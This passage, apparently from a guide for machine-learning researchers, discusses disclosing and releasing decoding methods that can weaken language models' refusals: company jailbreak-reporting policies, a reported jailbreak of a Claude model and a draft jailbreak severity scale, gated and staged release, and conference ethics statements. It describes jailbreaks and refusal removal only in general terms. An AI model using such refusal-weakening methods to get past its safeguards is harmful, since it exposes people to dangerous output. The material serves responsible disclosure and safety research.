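| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

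A sampler that weakens refusals would probably count as jailbreaking or harmful output, so many companies are likely to reject a report about it. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent on AI flaws and 103 as restrictive, a category that includes companies with no reporting channel. The remaining 46 clarified how they handle AI reports. Google and Meta are among the nine most supportive of these because they welcome reports of other AI flaws, but both exclude jailbreaks.

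The policies that mention AI also tend to promise researchers more in other ways. About two-thirds offer some legal protection, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31%. This may be because companies that have considered AI flaws have more experienced security teams.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI companies. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, which is one of the types of problem that companies are most likely to exclude. Companies and academic researchers concentrated instead on technical flaws.

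### Why companies treat jailbreaks separately

Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. In the study, eight said that such reports often showed too little impact, seven that the behaviour was expected of the model, and five that the results could not be reproduced. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be infeasible.

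A jailbreak differs from a flaw that lets one customer read another's messages, because the person who types the request usually wants the answer and no stranger's account is at risk. But it may still harm someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a scam. With a new sampler, the user may not have tried to bypass a safety filter at all.

An author can answer the complaint about reproducibility by reporting how often the method succeeds across many requests and random seeds, instead of showing a single alarming answer. The complaint that no patch exists is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, contrary to Google's view that fixes need long-term work. Their argument is more persuasive for a hosted model with a classifier filter than for a downloaded copy that relies on trained refusals.

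Publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer fixes it would let others use it, which is an obvious reason for confidentiality until then. Bounty programmes have other information to protect as well. Anthropic gives participants harmful biology questions, and making those questions or the details of the classifiers public would compromise the test.

Permanent secrecy about fixed jailbreaks is harder to defend. A company might reasonably worry that a technique it has blocked still works on other companies' models or would work again after small changes. But a secrecy agreement can leave the researcher unsure whether they may warn those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than the public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored, so they know the system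 well but also have a stake in changing it. They propose keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential but allowing a general account after the fix or an agreed period, which would meet most of the legitimate concerns on both sides.

### Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale

Even when a report reaches the right people, they may disagree about how serious it is. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

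The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

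That account comes from a company defending its own product, but the company did act on the report. It trained a classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published by Anthropic, runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four factors determine the level:

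- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth measures how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors score each factor and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is to use.

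One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have received a high score. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw. The score therefore reflects marginal risk, since it falls as public alternatives improve, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

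The scale covers only cybersecurity and is still a draft, so an author can't use it to grade a general rise in harmful compliance, but its four factors are a good outline for a report about a sampler. If the sampler weakens refusals no more than public tools do, the capability gain is close to zero, and the author can say so at the start of the report. If the gain is substantial, publication makes the other factors worse, because an installable package takes little skill to use and a public technique gets the full score for discoverability. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability. The author can therefore show a developer what a delay would and wouldn't achieve.

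### Safe harbour and a clearing house

Researchers may hesitate to report a finding if their test broke a company's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to obtain harmful output violates developers' usage policies. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and report what they find. Anthropic makes this promise in its security bounty policy, but the bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, so it is unclear how far the protection extends to them. The policy also presumes good faith only when researchers test for the sole purpose of finding and reporting flaws. A researcher who noticed weaker refusals by accident while studying prose style might not meet that condition.

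Piao and colleagues describe earlier calls for standard reporting procedures and legal protection for researchers. A stronger safe harbour would explicitly cover tests of refusals, including accidental discoveries, and would not make the company the only judge of good faith. This protection matters most for hosted services, because an author who runs an open-weight model on a private machine doesn't use the developer's systems, although the model's licence may still impose conditions.

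Companies can have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. A company with that concern has a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report, but this doesn't establish why any particular report went unanswered.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to handle reports about all developers' models. It would check the identity of anyone who submits a finding, grade each finding by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period for a fix. Researchers could then publish with credit and receive a reward funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to respond.

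An author whose sampler affects five open-weight models could send one report to the clearing house instead of searching for five contacts. A shared grade would also make it harder for a company to play down a finding about its own product. The main drawback is that the clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for theft. The clearing house would also need companies to cooperate, and those that exclude jailbreaks today might ignore its messages too.

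In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released an early version of such a system. FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage. It is worth trying when a developer has no suitable channel or has not replied, but an author should not count on it to produce a fix by a conference deadline.

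### A calendar for ICLR 2027

The notice period has to fit the conference's schedule, which includes steps that are hard to reverse. Full papers for ICLR 2027 were due on 16 September 2026. An author who wanted to give developers 90 days' notice before submitting had to report by 18 June, and so had to finish the refusal test in early June.

| Date | Event | What it means for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
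| 18 June 2026 | 90 days before the deadline | Last day to report with full notice |
| 11 September | Abstracts due | Reviewers use abstracts to choose papers |
| 16 September | Full papers due | Last chance to withdraw and have the paper deleted |
| 29 October | Reviews released and public discussion opens | The author should expect the paper to be public by now |
| 11 November | Public discussion ends | Last day for revisions during review |
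| 9 December | Decisions | ICLR reveals the authors' names, even on rejected papers |

ICLR's guidelines don't give an exact date for making submitted papers public. The reviews become public on 29 October, when anyone who is logged in can comment, so the papers should be readable by then. Ninety days before that date is 31 July, so an author who reported between 18 June and 31 July could have given developers 90 days before the public discussion, but not before submission. Counting back from the submission deadline is safer because reviewers see the paper earlier and the release date is unclear. The author should also hold back any preprint, which ICLR permits during review, until the agreed date.

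A developer's request for more time can arrive too late to keep a paper private. ICLR deletes a paper withdrawn before the submission deadline, but a paper withdrawn later stays online in a public section, and ICLR immediately reveals the authors' names. Revising the paper doesn't hide the earlier text, because the original submission remains on record and ICLR displays the changes. An author who had not reached agreement with a developer by 16 September had to decide that day whether everything in the submitted file could safely become public.

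Code needs the same care. ICLR warns that a code archive uploaded with the paper, or a link printed in it, becomes public with the submission. Authors can instead wait until the discussion forums open and post a link in a comment visible only to reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviews). This lets reviewers check a sampler while a developer is still working on a fix.

Suppose the author finished the test on 1 August, 46 days before the deadline. If the sampler weakened refusals only about as much as public tools do, the author could notify the developers that day and submit as planned. If the effect was much larger and a hosting company needed time to respond, the author could ask the company whether 46 days would be enough, or submit a version that reported the effect without the settings that caused it, though reviewers would find that result harder to check. If the paper needed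 those settings to support its claims and the company had a credible plan for a fix, the author should wait for the next conference.

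## Deciding what to release

After testing a decoding method and agreeing on a date with any developers it affects, the author still has to decide what to publish. The author can treat each part of the paper differently, and should weigh how much withholding it would hamper researchers who want to check the work against how long it would delay someone who wants to misuse the method.

### The parts of a decoding paper

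These are rough estimates for an ordinary sampler that runs on open-weight models.

| Part | What withholding it costs other researchers | How long it delays misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Very high, since there is no paper without it | Until someone else has the same idea |
| Formula | Very high, since readers can't tell what the method does | Days to months, depending on how much the idea gives away |
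| Code | Moderate, since they have to rebuild it | Hours or days once the formula is public |
| Default settings | High, since the results depend on them | Very little, because users can try other values |
| Phrase list or steering vector | Moderate to high | An hour for a short list, weeks for a vector that took training |
| Altered model | Moderate, if they have the code and hardware to retrain it | Days or weeks |
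| Test prompts | Low, if the author used a public set | Very little |
| Harmful outputs | Low, if the paper gives the counts | Very little, but fewer people see the text |

Withholding the code achieves little once the formula is published, because a programmer could write a simple sampler, such as top-p, in about five lines. Withholding it would hurt honest researchers more, because a small mistake in their own version could change the results and they would have no original to compare it with. Antislop takes longer to rebuild, but Paech and colleagues released its code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

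Most of the work behind a method can go into producing its phrase lists or steering vectors. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its output in some direction, such as towards politeness or refusal. Making one takes data, computing power and access to the model's parameters, while applying it takes a few lines of code. If a vector affects refusals, withholding it may therefore delay misuse more than withholding the program that applies it.

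An altered model is the easiest part of the research to misuse, because people can run it like any other download. Withholding it may do little to stop a determined person, however. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that versions without refusals appear within days of the release of nearly every popular open-weight model. The people most at risk from a researcher's altered model may be those who download it for its prose and don't know that its refusals are weaker.

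### Full release and safer defaults

Full release suits most samplers, since they add little risk and other researchers can check everything. But the author gives up control of every part at once, including any part not needed for checking the work.

Safer defaults protect people who run a method without changing its settings. An author might choose the lowest ban strength that still removes most clichés, or leave out a setting that reverses a detoxifying decoder. A sampler meant for high temperatures could include Howard and colleagues' trial run by default so the model keeps more of its refusals. The program could also display a warning when a user's ban list contains phrases common in safety advice.

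Safer defaults are worth having when the main danger is that someone will weaken a safety filter by accident. They add almost no work for other researchers if the paper also gives the settings used in its experiments. They do not stop a malicious user, who can change the setting or delete the check.

### Use-restricting licences

A use-restricting licence lets people copy a work but forbids certain uses, such as harassment, disinformation or breaking the law. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online licence generator with 10 mandatory restrictions and 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Earlier licences of this kind mostly covered models and their uses, but nearly half of the 308 covered source code, so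 an author could put such a licence on a sampler.

These licences are common, but their share has fallen. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, had RAIL licences in January 2024. By 2025, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models had use restrictions. If the two studies classified licences in the same way, the number of restricted models rose from about 42,000 to 79,000 while their share halved.

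Copyright generally protects code as written, not the method behind it, so a licence on a sampler's code does not bind someone who writes a new version from the published formula. A licence works better for a trained scoring model or a large dataset, which most people would copy instead of rebuilding.

Licences that restrict use also conflict with the free software movement's principle that anyone should be able to run a program for any purpose. Some projects may therefore be unable to include a sampler released under such a licence, even for harmless uses, and an author who releases a safety improvement this way would lose some of the companies that might have adopted it.

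### Whether anyone enforces licences

The evidence on compliance with licence restrictions is discouraging. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers used a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictive clauses. This figure doesn't measure harmful use, and many of the developers may not have read the terms, but people who received those applications would have had no notice of the restrictions.

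Software can catch some of these errors. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in applications. Finding out how people use a work is harder. A code scanner can detect that a program contains a licensed sampler, but not that its user is writing fake reviews. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking use "severely lacking" and suggest that watermarks and better ways to report violations could help. A small research group would probably learn of a violation only if someone complained.

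*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one in 2022 and one in 2023, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A licence can therefore give a host grounds to take down a copy. But removal from one site doesn't delete copies elsewhere, and a rule against harmful uses can also be used to suppress political speech.

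The Hippocratic License appears more enforceable, at least in theory. DeLeeuw chose version 3.0 for BioRefusalAudit, the audit of refusals in small open-weight models. The licence bars uses that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits, and the chosen version has 13 additional modules, one of which forbids use in weapons systems. DeLeeuw argues that a violation would allow a civil claim, which the permissive MIT and Apache licences would not. But DeLeeuw cites no example of such a claim, and an independent researcher would first have to identify the violator and pay for a lawyer.

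A licence is still useful as a statement of intended use, and it gives a careful company a reason to stay within those limits. An author should not count a licence as a barrier when estimating how many people could misuse a method.

### Gated release

Gated release means giving part of the research only to people who apply and pass a check. The check can be as light as a signed promise, known as an attestation, or as thorough as confirming the applicant's identity, employer and research plan. If an attestation is the only check, a malicious applicant can pass it by lying.

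Vetting applicants is stronger, but somebody has to read the applications, apply the same standard to each, and keep doing so after the student who wrote the code has left. The author should therefore publish the criteria, a time limit for replies, and the name of the person or institution responsible. Without published criteria, vetting tends to favour applicants from famous laboratories over independent researchers who may have equally good reasons to check the work.

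A gate also fails as soon as one approved person passes the files on. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted the parameters on a public forum. A small file, such as a steering vector, would be at least as easy to leak. A gate is most useful when few people want the file and the author knows most of them.

### GPT-2 and staged release

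In a staged release, the author publishes a less powerful or less complete version first and the rest later, after watching how people use it. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months, with the largest last.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version |
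|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Brown University graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own full-size version of the model in August, about six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that repeating their work would cost around $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI released its full-size model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

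That outcome may mean that the danger was never great and the delay mostly inconvenienced other researchers. Or it may mean that the delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. Nobody can rerun 2019 with an immediate release, so the episode can't show whether staging prevented harm. It does show that the restriction could hold for at most about six months, for a model that cost tens of thousands of dollars to rebuild.

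Releasing a sampler's code in stages would gain far less time, but an author could still stage the release of parts that take effort to rebuild. For example, the paper and code might appear first, and a trained scoring model three months later if no serious problem emerges. The author should decide in advance what would stop the next stage, such as a replication that finds a much larger effect on refusals, because without such a condition staging only delays the release.

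### Three release plans from 2026

Three papers from 2026 that deal directly with refusals differ in which parts they release. They aren't about samplers, but they required the same decisions about code, vectors, models and prompts.

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a way to strengthen a model's refusals by changing only the parameters that contribute most to refusing, typically less than 5% of the total. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests about crime rose from 42.2% to 83.6%, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the same tools could weaken refusals, with much less computing than retraining.

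They plan to release the training code, the evaluation software and the strengthened models. People who want the vectors that describe each change, or the maps of which parameters matter, will have to apply and pass vetting. The plan sensibly separates the useful product from the parts that would most help an attacker. But it doesn't specify who will vet applicants or by what criteria, and a skilled person may be able to reproduce the restricted parts using the public training code. If the original model is public, someone can also learn a good deal about the alteration by comparing the two models. Before relying on restricted access, authors should ask a colleague how much of the restricted material someone could reconstruct from the rest.

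For BioRefusalAudit, DeLeeuw sorted 75 test prompts into three tiers. The 53 prompts in the two milder tiers are public under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit, so the Hippocratic License on the code does not restrict them. The other 22, which come closest to real hazards, are available to people who sign an attestation. DeLeeuw describes no check on who signs. That may be proportionate, since none of the public prompts includes laboratory procedures, but other researchers have to sign the attestation to repeat the results on the prompts that matter most.

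Russinovich goes furthest in withholding models, having released none of those trained with the Fool's Gold defense. The defense trains an open-weight model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to give plausible but wrong answers to dangerous requests. In the seven models that met the study's criteria, 51% to 90% of such answers contained a serious error, according to an AI judge.

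One reason for this is safety, since a wrong answer can be more dangerous than the right one. In the audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers were rated as possibly increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. People who unknowingly downloaded a tampered copy could also get false answers stated with confidence. Russinovich wants any future release to include a warning and a way to trace where a copy came from.

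Withholding the defended models loses little protection in this case, because the defence fails if an attacker can get the undefended original, and Russinovich tested it on models that were already public. The defence would help only when a developer builds it into a new model from the start.

| Plan | Open | Restricted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasliwal and colleagues | Training code, evaluation software, strengthened models | Vectors and parameter maps, after vetting | Nothing further stated |
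| DeLeeuw | Code under a use-restricting licence, 53 prompts | 22 prompts, after attestation | Nothing further stated |
| Russinovich | Training and test software, settings, numerical results | Full judging instructions and worked examples, for vetted researchers | Defended and attacked models, wrong answers used in training, harmful text |

None of the three papers reports how many people applied for access, how many were refused, or whether restricted material leaked, so they are evidence of what careful authors consider reasonable but not of how well the restrictions work.

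### Safeguards and reproducibility

Conferences ask for both caution and openness. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. It also asks authors to make code, parameters and settings accessible for outside scrutiny, and to give enough information for others to reproduce the results. ACL Rolling Review's checklist includes gated release among the precautions for authors to consider, and it also covers reproducibility.

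A paper can withhold harmful text and still let readers reproduce its results in some ways, because reproduction can mean recalculating the statistics, applying the method to new data, or repeating the original experiment exactly. Russinovich publishes the judge's numerical verdicts, so readers can recalculate the statistics without seeing any harmful text, and the training software lets them try the method on their own data. The paper acknowledges that an exact repetition needs restricted material. The published file lists include hashes, or digital fingerprints, so a researcher who later gains access can confirm that the files are the original ones.

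NeurIPS leaves some room to withhold material for safety reasons. It requires information "sufficient for the reproduction of results", which can include code, data or model parameters. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) adds "descriptions of the code" to that list. It also requires authors whose code is not self-contained to explain why, and gives special hardware and software that isn't free as examples of acceptable reasons. Safety is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, so an author who can describe a specific risk has a reasonable argument.

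Authors can also show reviewers material that they withhold from the published version, such as a phrase list. NeurIPS reviewers may use submitted code and data only for the review and must not share them. An archive submitted with an ICLR paper would become public, so authors there need to send the material in a private comment to reviewers instead.

For most samplers, there is little conflict between reproducibility and safety. Other researchers need the formula, code, settings and names of the public request sets, and none of these is worth withholding if the effect on refusals is small. The decision is harder when a paper's main result depends on a restricted list or vector. The author should publish a harmless substitute that runs the same code, such as a list of flower names, and state exactly which results readers cannot repeat without the restricted material.

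### Correcting a method after publication

Problems can emerge months later, when somebody runs the sampler on a model released after the original test. Suppose an author recommended a ban strength of 0.4, and a new model's harmful compliance rate is 4% with ordinary sampling, 4.5% at a ban strength of 0.2 and 9% at 0.4. The author can make 0.2 the default in a new version of the code, and put a warning at the top of the repository's front page that gives the affected model, the old setting and the measured rates. A new version of the paper should report the same figures, because many readers will never look at the repository.

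Changing the default affects only people who update. Many projects fix the version of each package they use so that updates don't break anything, and others will have copied the sampler into their own software. The author should write to the maintainers of the largest projects that use the sampler. Python's public package index lets authors mark a release as "yanked", which makes installation programs skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. New users are then less likely to install the old default, and existing projects keep working.

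Removing released code rarely works. If an author deletes a public GitHub repository, other users' copies on the site remain, as do downloads on private machines. Research datasets have the same problem. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reminded people not to use DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of surveillance images that had already been taken down. Conferences can discourage researchers from using withdrawn work in later papers, but they can't delete the remaining copies, and they have no influence over people who don't publish.

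Removing a release also prevents others from checking the original results or testing a repair against them. For a sampler, it is usually better to leave the old version available with a prominent warning. Removal is still worthwhile for material that has little research value and does harm by being easy to find, such as a file of harmful completions published by mistake. The author should leave a notice in its place so that people with copies can learn what was wrong.

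### Release decisions for a phrase-suppressing sampler

Suppose an author has built a sampler that avoids listed phrases, trained a model to avoid the same phrases permanently, and tested both against the strongest public tool for blocking phrases. In the table, "notice" means the affected developers have had the agreed time to respond.

If the confidence interval is too wide to tell which column applies, the author should run more requests. If that isn't possible, it makes sense to follow the stricter column for the default settings and the trained model, where caution does little to hinder other researchers, and the more open column for everything else.

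| Part | Weakens refusals no more than public tools | Weakens refusals clearly more |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and formula | Publish | Publish after notice |
| Code | Publish | Publish after notice, with a warning |
| Default settings | Publish with the test results | Lower the ban strength and report the effect of higher values |
| List of clichés | Publish after removing phrases that also occur in refusals | Do the same, then repeat the test |
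| Lists written to test misuse | Withhold and describe in general terms | Withhold, but show to reviewers and affected developers in confidence |
| Trained model | Publish if its own refusal test is clean | Withhold, or gate if other researchers need it |
| Harmful test requests | Name the public set | Name the public set, but not the requests that succeed |
| Harmful outputs | Withhold and give the counts | Withhold, but let a vetted researcher read a sample |

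## Writing the ethics statement

Once authors have decided what to release, they have to explain the decision in the paper, usually in the ethics statement. For a decoding method, a useful statement covers what harm the authors considered, how they tested for it, what they released or held back, and whom they warned. Most conferences ask for less, and some don't require a statement.

### What each venue requires

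The table compares four conferences for machine-learning and language research with the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). "Desk rejection" means the organisers reject a paper without a full review.

| Venue | What authors must do | Where the discussion goes | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Complete a checklist and follow the Code of Ethics | Checklist after the references, outside the page limit; discussion of harms anywhere in the paper | Desk rejection if there is no checklist |
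| ICML 2026 | Make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss direct risks | Impact statement, outside the page limit | Automatic rejection if the paper breaks the format rules |
| ICLR 2027 | Acknowledge the Code of Ethics; a statement is only recommended | Before the references, at most one page, outside the page limit | No penalty if the paper raises no ethical issue |
| ACL Rolling Review | Complete a checklist on the submission form and discuss impacts in the paper | Optional ethics section, outside the page limit | Desk rejection if answers systematically lack a section reference or a reason |
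| TMLR | Discuss negative impacts and remedies where applicable | In the paper | Feedback from reviewers; rejection only in rare cases |

The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or N/A and a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers can read the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. The three questions that matter most for a decoding method are whether the research conforms to the Code of Ethics (question 9), whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts (question 10), and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse (question 11). A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection if the authors justify it.

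According to its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS no longer requires a separate section on broader impacts, but any discussion of harms has to fit within the page limit and may displace results. But ICLR, ICML and ACL Rolling Review don't count the statement toward the page limit.

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors whose papers expose a security vulnerability should also follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. If a sampler weakens refusals, the owner may have no such procedure, since several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. The author can then state whom they contacted and when. Under the Code, researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities should also recommend or implement protections. For a sampler, a reasonable start would be to advise companies to test their chatbot's refusals with it before adopting it. If authors break the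 Code, NeurIPS may revoke their paper's publication, share their names with other conferences and inform their institutions.

ICML wants authors to explain their decisions and strongly encourages them to propose remedies where feasible. It does not require them to cover remote uses of general-purpose methods comprehensively. The impact statement has no length limit. ICML automatically rejects submissions in the wrong format, so including the statement is safest, even if it is only one sentence long.

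ICLR leaves more to the author's judgement. It recommends a statement when authors feel that their paper raises questions under its Code of Ethics, and its list of topics includes potentially harmful methods. A sampler that lets users suppress any phrase fits that description. But authors who have never thought about refusals, and who most need the reminder, will see no reason to write a statement. Authors who left the statement out of an ICLR 2027 submission can add it in a revision until 11 November 2026.

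The Code still applies to ICLR authors who skip the statement. Under ICLR's rules, researchers should disclose a system's potential problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. For a sampler, those parties would include the companies that host models and the developers who trained them.

TMLR wants authors to avoid "excessive speculation", but its reviewers also judge how deeply a paper considers its ethical consequences. If a paper presents a new attack, TMLR expects it to include defences as well. An ordinary sampler is not an attack, but a paper reporting that its sampler makes a model refuse far less often comes close to presenting one. Its author should offer a remedy, such as a lower default strength.

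TMLR borrows this expectation from computer security, where the norms are stricter. Lent and colleagues describe three: planning a study to minimise harm, coordinating disclosure, and publishing enough, including code, for defenders to protect themselves. For language research, they recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. Authors who can't do this, or who withhold their code, should explain why.

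### From impact statements to checklists

In 2018, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues called for changes to peer review in the article *It's Time to Do Something*. TMLR's guidelines still quote their argument that researchers cannot "simply assume" that their work will benefit the world. NeurIPS took up a similar idea in 2020, when it required papers to include a broader impact statement.

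A year later, NeurIPS (2021) introduced its checklist, which covered ethics, reproducibility and other matters. Dozens of researchers contributed to it, borrowing from existing templates for documenting datasets and models and from the ethics questions of NAACL, a language technology conference. Under the 2021 guidelines, authors could choose whether to explain their answers. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS asks authors to explain every answer, even N/A, which makes the checklist harder to complete without thinking.

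ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and partly on two others from language research. In February 2024, questions on its submission form replaced the separate PDF that authors had attached to their papers. ICML adapted its research ethics rules from the NeurIPS Code, and TMLR adapted its guidelines from an earlier NeurIPS document. ICLR's Code of Ethics, which the organisers last reviewed in August 2020, draws instead on the professional code of the Association for Computing Machinery and on several codes of research conduct.

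The NeurIPS, ICML, TMLR and ACL Rolling Review rules have a common origin, so a statement is easier to reuse when a paper moves between those venues, but the rules also have similar gaps. Their examples of harm include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, yet no venue in the table asks directly whether a method changes a model's refusals. A researcher submitting a paper on a sampler could answer every question honestly and mention disinformation without ever considering the sampler's effect on refusals, which is the easiest effect to foresee and test.

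### What 80 security papers contained

Lent and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what authors write when their subject is plainly sensitive. It covers 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, all from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's publications. The team searched for "security" together with terms for common attacks, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They read the titles, and the abstracts where a title was unclear, and kept the relevant papers. A search in January 2024 produced 60 papers from 2019 to 2023, and another in November 2024 added 20 from that year.

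Of the 80 papers, 41 had no discussion of ethics. About 37% mentioned misuse. None discussed dual use, which the researchers counted separately, or declared coordinated disclosure. About 36% had no usable public code, because the paper didn't link to any, the link was broken or the repository was empty.

The count of papers without an ethics discussion is probably not an overcount. If a paper had no ethics section, Lent and colleagues checked its impact statement, conclusion, limitations and introduction, then searched the full text for words containing "ethic". A short remark could therefore have counted as a discussion.

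The disclosure figure is harder to interpret. It covers only what authors wrote, and some may have warned a company without mentioning it. Many also experimented on models they had trained themselves or on old ones such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Lent and colleagues reply that people still use BERT, so its developer could benefit from a report.

Lent and colleagues estimate that the sample includes at least 35% of the security papers at the main ACL venues. It excludes machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, and unreviewed preprints, where they fear that practice is worse. It also contains only papers about attacks and defences, so the percentages can't be applied to papers on ordinary samplers.

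The survey also found that authors disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Claims of no risk were more common in papers that presented defences. Some authors wrote that people were unlikely to misuse their defence, and others that misuse was impossible. One group, however, acknowledged that attackers could study a defence to get around it. Researchers who develop a protective decoding method should consider this risk too, because an attacker who knows how a filter scores tokens may learn what it overlooks.

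Lent and colleagues give examples of better practice. One team planted invented personal details in its training data so that an experiment on recovering private information would not expose real people. Another reported a flaw to OpenAI, waited until the company had responded and reduced the risk, and described this in the paper. Both teams could write specific statements because they had taken precautions during the research.

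### Formality or reflection

Many researchers suspect that ethics statements are a formality. Lent and colleagues warn against the "rhetorical post-hoc ethical statement", which an author adds after the experiments are finished, when it is too late to change anything. Several decoding papers lend some support to this criticism, since they gave generic warnings but seldom tested refusals.

Venue rules may encourage vague ethics statements, because most venues accept them and authors may fear that a specific statement will give a hostile reviewer something to attack. NeurIPS tries to remove that fear by telling reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and negative impacts. It is unclear how far reviewers follow this instruction, so a cautious author may still avoid specifics.

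Defenders of the requirement reply that writing a statement makes people think. NeurIPS encourages authors to read the checklist early because it will "likely" improve their research, and ACL Rolling Review gives the same advice. Both reflect what the organisers expect rather than measured effects. The survey by Kaffee and colleagues offers indirect support, since respondents thought about misuse mainly while choosing a topic and while writing. If authors already reflect while writing, a required question could direct their attention to a particular risk, though by then it may be too late to add an experiment.

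The history of min-p gives the reply a little more support. The min-p paper's ethics statement described a possible risk to safety training, which the paper did not test. Allen Roush, one of its authors, later co-wrote the paper on refusal-gated decoding, which did test for such a risk. Writing the earlier statement may have contributed to the later research, or Roush and his colleagues may have become interested in the problem for other reasons.

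A better test would compare what researchers do rather than what they write. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an institutional review board. It could send a short set of ethics questions to a random half of willing research groups several months before the deadline. If more papers from that half included a relevant safety test or a warning to developers, that would be good evidence that the questions prompt useful reflection. If the statements became longer but nothing else changed, the result would support the critics.

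Without such evidence, it is reasonable to expect little from a statement written on the night of the deadline. An author can get more from the statement by drafting it before the main experiments and leaving blanks for the results. For example, a blank after "the harmful compliance rate changed from" reminds the author to run that test.

### A weak statement and a rewrite

Suppose a team has built a sampler that steers a model away from listed phrases and lets users supply their own list. The team, the sampler and the results are invented. The first draft of the ethics statement reads:

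> Our method is intended for creative writing and does not target safety filters. Bad actors could misuse any language technology, including ours, and we encourage responsible use. Our work follows the Code of Ethics and involved no human subjects.

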